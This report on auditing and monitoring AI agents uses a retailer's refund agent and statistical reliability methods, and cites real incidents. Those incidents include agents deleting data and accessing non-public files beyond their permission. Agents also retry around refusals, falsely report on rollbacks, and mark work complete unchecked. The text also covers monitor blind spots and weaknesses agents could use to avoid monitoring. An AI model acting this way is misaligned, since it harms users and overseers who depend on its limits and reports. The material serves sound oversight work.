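People who want to know what an agent did often ask it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the loss affected data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, could not recover the data. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that the AI Incident Database quotes, that the rollback had worked.

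Those statements were not equally reliable. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the statement about the rollback was false, and if Lemkin had relied on it, he might have given up on data that he could recover. Nobody can check the claim of panic, because the model produced that explanation afterwards, in answer to a question. An agent's account can suggest where to look, but someone has to check it against the database's own log and backups.

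An agent's report that it has finished a task is also testimony. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied how often a coding agent checks its work before handing it back. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer, Khan, used GitHub Copilot for real work between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one developer prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent made no check after its last edit, such as running a test, building the program or opening the changed page in a browser.

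A set of rules labelled 25.1% of the episodes unverified. Khan inspected a random sample of 30 episodes from each group and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the unverified share at about 23.4% (0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30), with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

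The data cover one developer and one product, and the same person wrote the rules and judged the samples. The share also depends on how the rules define a check. The first version gave 42.1%, largely because it missed some of the informal ways in which the agent tested its work. The final rules count a check even if it failed, and they miss any tests the developer ran by hand. An unverified edit may also be correct. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but "completed" was clearly not a reliable sign that the agent had checked anything.

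A smaller finding is that 40 of the 3,548 edits the agent requested never succeeded. A log that counted requests as completed edits would have included them. The retailer should likewise count a refund as paid when it appears in the ledger, not when the agent proposes it.

### Who builds the trail and who protects it

An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, during a run and afterwards. This usually takes work from more than one organisation. The agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their details, results and any available reasoning, and should give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer, in this case the retailer, has to adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs from tampering and connect them to alerts. When agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the coordinating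 software has to keep their audit trails consistent.

The logs also need protection because they can expose secrets to anyone who reads them. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own hash-chained log left out all message content and contained no such text. Storage and verification time are weak reasons not to keep such a log, since theirs took up a fifth of the space of the raw logs and a laptop verified its 42,398 events in about a third of a second.

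Under this division of work, the retailer protects the evidence that others will use to judge it, so the deposited hashes and the outside payment records matter. The retailer has to arrange the deposits before it starts counting refunds towards a clean record, because a hash deposited today cannot show whether last month's entries were altered before the retailer computed the hash.

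## Monitoring: finding bad behaviour in live use

A complete, unaltered log can still contain many bad refunds. The retailer's second premise is that people noticed the failures in the record.

### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Example | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Flag any refund larger than the price of the order | Failures that someone foresaw and could define exactly | Anything that no rule describes |
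| Anomaly detection | Flag an hour with far more refunds than usual | Sudden changes | Rare failures, and failures present from the start |
| A second model as judge | A model compares each refund with the returns policy | Failures that depend on what the customer meant | Failures that leave no sign in the trace |
| Human review of samples | An employee reads 20 random traces a day | New kinds of failure, if they are common | Rare failures |
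| User complaints | A customer reports a missing refund | Harm that customers notice | Errors in the customer's favour |

A monitoring rule can cover a sequence of actions as well as a single one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website. After the site refused it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitor should flag this pattern. But agents often retry harmlessly after an error, so the rule would need to distinguish a refusal of permission from a slow server.

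Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a statistical baseline of normal behaviour. If refunds occur independently at an average of 250 a day, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 16. Three extra fraudulent refunds a day would not stand out in that total, although a count for each customer might reveal them if one person received all three. Slow changes can also go unnoticed if engineers keep updating the baseline, which is one reason to test for drift separately.

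A model judge reads the trace and gives a verdict or a score. It can detect that a customer first said the lamp never arrived and later said it arrived broken, which would be hard to write a rule for. But it may misread the returns policy in the same way as the agent, especially if both run on the same model.

### Before the action or after the session

A check made before an action can prevent harm. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a classifier that can block an action before it runs. Such a check has to be quick, and it can use only what has happened so far. Each false alarm delays or blocks a legitimate request.

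A review after the session can take longer and use the whole trace. If the customer mentions, two messages after the payment, that the lamp works perfectly, the review can take that into account, but the refund has already been paid. This may be acceptable for refunds, because the retailer can try to recover the money. A later review is too late to prevent a deletion unless the retailer holds each deletion for a day so that the review can finish first.

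Other failures appear only when someone compares several sessions. Arora says monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. To find these, the retailer would have to group traces by customer, by agent and by week. He also mentions agents that edit their own logs, which is another reason to keep a second record that the agent can't reach.

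### Why most alarms can be false

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that a monitor flags. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over 100,000 runs, which would take the retailer 100 days, the results would be:

| | Harmful runs | Acceptable runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
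| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. The monitor wrongly flags just 1% of acceptable runs, but there are so many acceptable runs that these false alarms far outnumber the harmful runs.

For the retailer, this comes to about 11 alarms a day, which would take one employee just under two hours to review at ten minutes each. A company with 100,000 runs a day would face 1,089 alarms daily and need about 23 people working eight-hour days to review them. Reviewers would dismiss about 11 false alarms for every real one.

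Reviewers who are used to false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. If they dismissed one real alarm in five, the company would act on only 72 of the 100 harmful runs, and the overall miss rate would rise from 10% to 28%. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity teams, whose analysts face thousands of alerts a day and often miss important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among these analysts.

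Reducing the false-alarm rate helps reviewers far more than reducing the miss rate. If the monitor missed only 5% of harmful runs, still fewer than 9% of its alarms would be real. If it instead raised false alarms on only 0.1% of acceptable runs, about 47% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms falls as the agent gets safer. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

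A second monitor can filter the alarms before a person sees them. Suppose it also misses 10% of harmful runs, raises false alarms on 5% of the acceptable runs it receives, and makes its mistakes independently of the first monitor. It would pass on 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the alarms that reviewers see would be real. But the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful runs, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone.

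### Calibrating a model judge against human labels

Measuring a monitor's error rates requires a definition of a bad action. Arora warns that organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents are allowed to do, then check them against a vague idea of good behaviour. The retailer could define a refund as bad if the item was outside the returns period, the amount exceeded the price paid or the warehouse's inspection contradicted the customer's story.

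Two employees can test the definition by labelling the same refunds separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their raw agreement can be misleading when bad refunds are rare. If each of them labelled a random 5% of refunds bad, they would agree on 90.5% of the refunds by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the employees actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, and the definition needs more work before a model can apply it.

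Once the employees agree on the labels, the retailer splits the refunds into two halves. Engineers use one half to adjust the judge's instructions and the other to measure its errors, because a judge can look accurate on the cases they used to tune it. Suppose the second half contains 50 bad refunds and 150 acceptable ones, and the judge gives each refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The daily figures below assume 250 refunds, of which one in 100 is bad.

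| Flag scores above | Bad refunds caught in the test | Acceptable refunds flagged in the test | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 of 50 | 6 of 150 | 2.25 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 35 of 50 | 1 of 150 | 1.75 | 1.65 |

At the lower threshold, 88% of the alarms in the test are real, but only about 19% would be real in live use, because the employees collected bad refunds for the test and so made them more common there than in live use. Reporting that a judge's alarms were "88% correct" would therefore mean little without also reporting the share of bad cases in the test.

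The lower threshold catches one more bad refund every two days, saving at most $50 a day, but adds 8.75 alarms a day to review. It is worthwhile only if each review costs less than about $5.70. For deletions, where one mistake can be serious, the retailer would probably accept many more false alarms.

The retailer can also use the error rates to estimate the share of all refunds that are bad. If the judge flags a share *f* of refunds, misses a share *m* of bad ones and raises false alarms on a share *a* of acceptable ones, the estimate is (*f* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*). With 5% flagged, a 10% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, the estimate is about 1.2%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the estimate falls to zero. A test with 150 acceptable refunds can't distinguish 4% from 5%, so the retailer would need far more labelled cases to rely on this estimate.

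### Estimating what a monitor misses

The miss rate from the calibration applies only to failures like the ones in the labelled set. The employees could include only the kinds of failure they knew about, so the set leaves out any that nobody has noticed. There are three common ways to look for these unnoticed failures, and each has a weakness.

The retailer can estimate the monitor's miss rate by planting test cases. If it inserts 50 bad refunds into the stream of traces, without telling the reviewers which they are, and the monitor flags 45, the estimated miss rate is 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The evaluation group METR used a similar method, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent that was pursuing something other than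 the ordinary task. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent's model and the monitor's model, so a result for one pair may not hold after either is upgraded.

Planted cases are a limited test because someone has to invent them, and real failures may be subtler or different. A monitor may catch every planted case only because those cases were easy to detect.

People can also review a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to plant, but it works poorly for rare ones. In the example of 100,000 runs, 10 harmful runs remain among 98,911 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has only about a 10% chance of finding any. If the monitor had missed half of the harmful runs, the reviewer would still have a 60% chance of finding none. The retailer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from large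 refunds and from runs that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling. Reviewers may also need evidence from outside the trace to recognise a bad refund.

The third method is to compare two independent monitors. Suppose monitor A finds 90 harmful runs and monitor B finds 60, people have confirmed them all, and 54 appear on both lists. Monitor A found 54 of B's 60, or 90%, so its estimated miss rate is 10%. If it found 90% of all harmful runs, there were about 100 in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

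The calculation depends on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes. Suppose there are another 50 harmful runs that neither monitor can detect. Neither monitor's list would change, so the estimate would still be 100 harmful runs and a 10% miss rate for monitor A, when it had actually missed 60 of 150, or 40%. Two models trained on similar data may well miss the same kinds of harmful run, so it is better to compare a model judge with something quite different, such as warehouse inspections.

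### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a model judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The judge has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people.

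Over five months, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, such incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

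The alert count suggests that false alarms were rare. Even if there were only 10 million runs and all 1,000 alerts were false, the false-alarm rate at moderate severity or above would be about 0.01%. A rate of 1% would have produced 100,000 alerts. OpenAI's reviewers had about seven a day, a manageable number. However, a high threshold also reduces the number of alerts, and it tends to raise the miss rate.

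OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. The employee reports serve as a check on the monitor, and this result is evidence that it catches the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice and think worth reporting. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

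A monitor's agreement with employees can't show how often it misses behaviour that they don't see. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug may read the final code but not the 40 commands that produced it. If the agent did something improper along the way and neither the engineer nor the monitor noticed, they would still agree. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real work. Its latest monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

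The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity, so it found no obvious scheming in a very large sample of runs. The large sample makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the monitor's ability to recognise subtle scheming is uncertain.

Runs that a monitor never receives also count as misses. In March, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring, mainly from unusual or local setups. In October, METR estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The two figures describe different traffic, so they don't show that coverage fell. But at 75% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs it examines would catch only about 68%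 of all harmful runs, if they were equally common in the unmonitored activity. METR also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

### Time to detection

Failures often do more harm the longer they last. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

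The agent itself exposed nothing. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that it took no technical action beyond posting the answer. A monitor could have flagged the post because nobody had approved it. A monitor that looked only for changes to access permissions would have found nothing in the agent's trace, because the employee who followed the advice made the change. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) notes that an employee told The Information that other security problems made the incident worse.

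Srikumar and Nguyen say the data was exposed for two hours before anyone caught the problem, but the press accounts don't explain how Meta noticed it. The two hours include both the time to detect the exposure and the time to end it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

Detection is useful only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. The retailer should decide in advance which alarms will suspend the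 agent, so that an employee doesn't have to make that decision alone at night.

Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 heads of security by the security company Trellix. Respondents estimated that it took about seven hours to detect an incident involving an insider and another eight to respond. These are estimates from memory, and most of the incidents involved people rather than agents. If the retailer were equally slow and requests arrived evenly around the clock, the agent could pay about 156 refunds, worth up to $15,600, and delete 31 accounts in those 15 hours.

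Some failures take much longer to come to light. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian website on June 18, but the company did not begin disclosing such incidents until September 23. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that in 59 public incidents collected by the security company Manifold, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. A company may know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it, so this is not the median time to detection. Still, a retailer that counts last week's refunds as clean may be including failures it has not yet found. It could count them only after complaints, inspections and reviews have had time to arrive.

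An operator that stores traces can search them again later. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for other unauthorised activity, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day, even though AI does much of it. The retailer would pay far less to search its 73 gigabytes a year, and could rerun an improved judge over the whole record whenever it discovered a new kind of failure.

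### What monitoring costs at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that mature infrastructure does not yet exist for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments. They add that agents are taking more consequential actions. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

Their example is a bank whose agents handle new clients. They say that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and that several companies would each hold part of the record without sharing it. Checking everything in real time costs even more. Anthropic found that classifiers which screen a model's outputs for policy violations could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. People then have to review the alarms, and to judge whether an agent discriminated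 against a client, they need to understand banking as well as know how to sort alerts.

The computing cost may be the easiest of these to reduce. Anthropic cut it from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on the small share it flagged. Those classifiers screen text rather than sequences of actions, so monitoring agents could cost more. But if the retailer spends $100 a day on its model, even 23% is only $23, compared with about $60 for the two hours of daily review at $30 an hour. A large company can also run a model judge over tens of millions of runs, as OpenAI does, although OpenAI makes its own models and still can't measure what the judge misses.

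Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes uses more heavily instead of trying to log every step. The retailer already does this by keeping the traces of every refund and deletion but only 5% of answers. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite network security, where engineers may record one packet in 1,000. At that rate, the retailer would keep the trace of about one deletion every 20 days.

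Some engineers would prefer to limit what agents can do in the first place, for example by running them in isolated environments. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures that someone predicted, while monitoring can find the others. Human review and some model judges can do this, but fixed rules, like limits, work only against predicted failures. Limits also make monitoring easier. If refunds are capped at $100, no monitor has to look for a $5,000 refund, and a missed failure does less damage.

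## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer's records are complete, its monitoring catches every failure, and the agent has just paid 3,000 refunds in a row without one. Relying on this record to predict future performance still depends on the third premise, that there were enough cases and that they resemble future ones.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, an agent that fails on 1 refund in 100 has about a 5% chance of processing 300 refunds without a failure.

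We can find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting this chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time for refunds | Time for deletions |
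|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.2 days | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 days | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120 days | 600 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 years | 16 years |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. The bound may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow a wrong deletion every 20 days, or about 18 a year.

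If the record contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. The retailer then needs about 4,700 cases to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, which takes 19 days for refunds and 95 for deletions. It can't restart the count after each failure and wait for 3,000 clean cases in a row, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds would achieve such a run by luck after about 76 days on average.

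### When some failures go unnoticed

If monitoring finds only a share *d* of failures, the chance that a case produces a detected failure is *d* × *p*. The rule of three then limits *d* × *p* to 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the failure rate *p* is 3/(*dn*).

With *d* = 0.5, the bound after 3,000 clean cases is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs 6,000 clean cases, which takes 24 days for refunds and 120 for deletions. Monitoring that finds every failure would let the retailer relax its control on deletions 60 days sooner.

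The retailer has to estimate *d* from tests of its monitoring, and should use a value near the low end of the plausible range. The test with 50 planted refunds was consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%, so *d* could be as low as 0.78. At that value, 3,000 clean refunds support a bound of only 1 in 780. For deletions, *d* could be much lower. If the retailer notices only one wrong deletion in ten, 60 clean days are compatible with a wrong deletion every two days. If nobody can detect a kind of failure, *d* is zero and no number of clean cases gives a bound.

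### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether anyone could show that software meets such a requirement. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without one. It therefore has a 50% chance of running as long again. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

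By the same formula, an agent with 12 clean days of refunds has about a 3% chance of getting through the next year without a bad refund.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

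Butler and Finelli also describe a possible exception for systems that receive few inputs in normal use but that engineers can test much faster. The retailer could, for instance, run 300,000 practice deletions in a few days instead of waiting 16 years for real ones. But someone also has to check whether each result was correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the software. At ten minutes per deletion, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. The practice customers would also differ from real ones.

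*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-record calculation to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

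It takes far more evidence to show an improvement. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the retailer's staff wrongly pay 1 refund in 1,000 and the agent's true error rate is 20% lower, the retailer would need about 124,000 refunds to have the same chance of showing that the agent is better, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. That would take 16 months, or almost seven years for deletions with the same error rates.

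Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. He calculated that millions would be enough to validate a target for fatal crashes in California and China, but Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its conventional cars already have so few fatal crashes. The amount of evidence needed thus depends heavily on the benchmark, and a retailer whose staff rarely make mistakes would find it harder to show that an AI agent does better.

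Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines, under which designers may never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and say the accepted solution is to add separate safety mechanisms. The retailer could keep deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days. Customers who noticed in time could then get their accounts back, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable.

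### Adding evidence from before the record

The rule of three leaves out what the retailer already knows from tests, earlier agents and the design of the system. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the record. The assessor first states a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the record begins, and then updates it as cases arrive. When the record has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in detail.

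Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which the assessor states a target failure rate, the probability that the system meets it and the lowest possible failure rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is within the bound the assessor wants to claim. With a clean record, this prior allows only two failure rates, the target itself and a rate just above the bound.

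Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, and its target is 1 in 10,000. If the retailer is 90% sure beforehand that the agent meets the target, the odds that it does are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Each clean case multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so the retailer needs about 830 clean cases.

| Prior probability that the agent meets its target | Clean cases needed | Days of refunds | Days of deletions |
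|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 3 | 17 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 13 | 65 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 23 | 114 |

A strong prior reduces the 3,000 cases required by the rule of three by almost three quarters, while a weak one nearly doubles them. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. An assessor who was 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers needed 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, while one who was 10% sure needed 476 million.

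If the retailer's engineers put the prior at 90% and its fraud team puts it at 10%, a clean record of 23 days on refunds would satisfy both. For deletions, the fraud team would need over three months more of clean records than the engineers. With a bound of 1 in 100,000 and a target of 1 in a million, the engineers would need 4.5 years of clean deletions and the fraud team 31. The prior matters most for claims about very rare failures, where the retailer can't collect enough cases to settle the disagreement.

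A strong supplier history could support a 90% prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successful agents out of eight would give 90%. But all eight would have to resemble the retailer's agent, and showing that just one of them met a target of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases.

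The retailer might also base its prior on the design. If the agent proposes a wrong deletion in 1 in 100 cases, and a second model misses 1 in 100 wrong deletions, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

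The conservative method also limits how much a strong prior can help. Zhao and colleagues show that no number of clean cases will support a bound stricter than the target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that the system is better than that. Suppose the assessor with the 90% prior thinks that even the best agent would fail at least once in a million cases. A single failure then raises the number of cases needed from 830 to about 7,660, because the stated beliefs allow for an agent that almost never fails, and such an agent would be very unlikely to produce the failure.

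The level of detail in the record can also matter after a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a monitor that can make a driverless car intervene when it should not, or fail to intervene when it should. With a clean record, distinguishing between these two types of failure made no difference to the number of cases needed. After one failure, however, a record that omitted its type could make the monitor look too good. In one version of the analysis, an assessor who knew the type lost all confidence in the monitor, and no number of later successes could restore it. This assessor had set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type, so it remained possible that a good monitor would almost never make that particular mistake.

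This gives the retailer a reason to record whether each bad refund was an overpayment, a duplicate or a fraud. Salako and Muhammad do not model labelling mistakes, so the retailer would still have to allow for missed failures separately.

### When the cases are not independent or typical

These calculations assume that cases are independent and come from a stable mix of requests. Suppose that most refund requests come in groups of ten almost identical ones, as might happen after a faulty batch of lamps. If the agent treats every request in a group the same way, 3,000 refunds provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

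When cases are similar, a clean record can be less convincing than one with a few failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, for driverless cars, that failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow towards certainty. This is plausibly because a clean record may contain the same success many times, while scattered failures are evidence that results vary from case to case.

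Failures can also come in clusters. Suppose that on one day in 100 the order database returns old prices, and the agent pays 50 wrong refunds. Its long-run failure rate is 1 in 500 refunds. If the failures were independent, the agent would have only about a 0.2% chance of making 3,000 refunds, or 12 days' worth, without a failure. Because they are clustered, the chance is 89%. The retailer should count days instead of refunds here, and would need 300 clean days to show that bad days occur less than once in 100.

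The failure rate can also change with the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent fails in 1 out of 100 refunds above $90 and 1 out of 10,000 smaller ones. With ten large refunds a day out of 250, the overall rate is about 1 in 2,000. If Christmas returns raise the number of large refunds to 100 out of 250, the rate becomes about 1 in 250, although the agent is no worse at either kind of refund. The retailer can account for this by keeping a separate bound for each kind and recalculating the overall bound when the mix changes.

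A record is harder to carry over to a new environment. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor was 99% sure that a second city was no more dangerous for the car, the car needed another 19 million miles there. If the assessor was only 80% sure, it needed 170 million. This was more than the first city had required, because the assessor had started out 90% sure that the car met its target there. A retailer that enters a new country may likewise save little time by relying on its old record. Changes to the agent itself raise similar questions, which are part of the problem of drift.

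Attackers are a different problem because they choose their requests. The agent may handle 3,000 honest customers correctly and still pay anyone who claims a courier has stolen the parcel. A fraudster who discovers this could make the agent fail on nearly every request. The clean record gives no bound on such losses, because it does not include the requests an attacker will make next. Testers can look for these weaknesses, but a cap on the total paid per customer limits the loss even if they miss one.

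A combined count gives a misleading bound on the error rate for less common action classes. Over three days, the retailer's agent completes 3,000 requests, which would support a combined bound of 1 in 1,000. Only 150 of these are deletions, so the bound for deletions alone is 1 in 50. If the retailer relied on the combined figure, it could remove the approval step for deletions when the evidence was still consistent with one wrong deletion a day.

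### Counting severity separately from frequency

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers on that measure. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was still compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

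The same applies to failures within one action class. Suppose 1 refund in 100 is $50 too high, and 1 in 100,000 reveals another customer's data, at a cost of $50,000. Each problem costs an average of 50 cents per refund. In 3,000 refunds, the retailer would expect about 30 overpayments but have a 97% chance of seeing no data leak. Fixing the overpayments would cut the overall failure rate by more than 99% but leave half of the expected loss.

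Counting failures separately by severity shows this gap. The retailer could tolerate a small overpayment in 1 refund out of 100 and test for that rate within two days. It would need 3.3 years of clean refunds to show that data leaks occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 refunds, so it has much more reason to prevent leaks by design, for example by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving.

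### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a failure if a control or luck had not prevented it. Near misses are usually more common than failures, so they provide information sooner. Suppose the agent proposes 3,000 account deletions in 60 days, the employee stops 30 that would have been wrong, and nobody finds a wrong deletion among the rest. The ledger of completed deletions is clean, but at least 1% of the agent's proposals were wrong. Without the employee, it would have wrongly deleted an account every two days on average.

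Near misses can also suggest that some failures went unnoticed. If the employee catches four out of five wrong deletions, and caught 30, there were probably about 37, and seven got through. The chance that none got through is well under 1%. So if the record shows no failures, either the employee catches more wrong deletions than the retailer thought, or some got through and nobody found them.

The retailer first has to establish that the refused deletions were wrong, since the employee may have refused some that the customer wanted. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a safety monitor. If a car brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that it needed to brake. Researchers can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, but the answer depends on their model. For many deletions, the retailer can more easily ask the customers what they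 wanted.

Trends in near misses are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on an extrapolated trend in disengagements, where a human driver takes over from a driverless car. A fall in refused deletions from 30 to 10 could mean that the agent had improved, or that the employee had stopped reading the requests carefully. The retailer could tell which by planting a few wrong proposals, with the deletion tool disconnected, and checking whether the employee still refused them.

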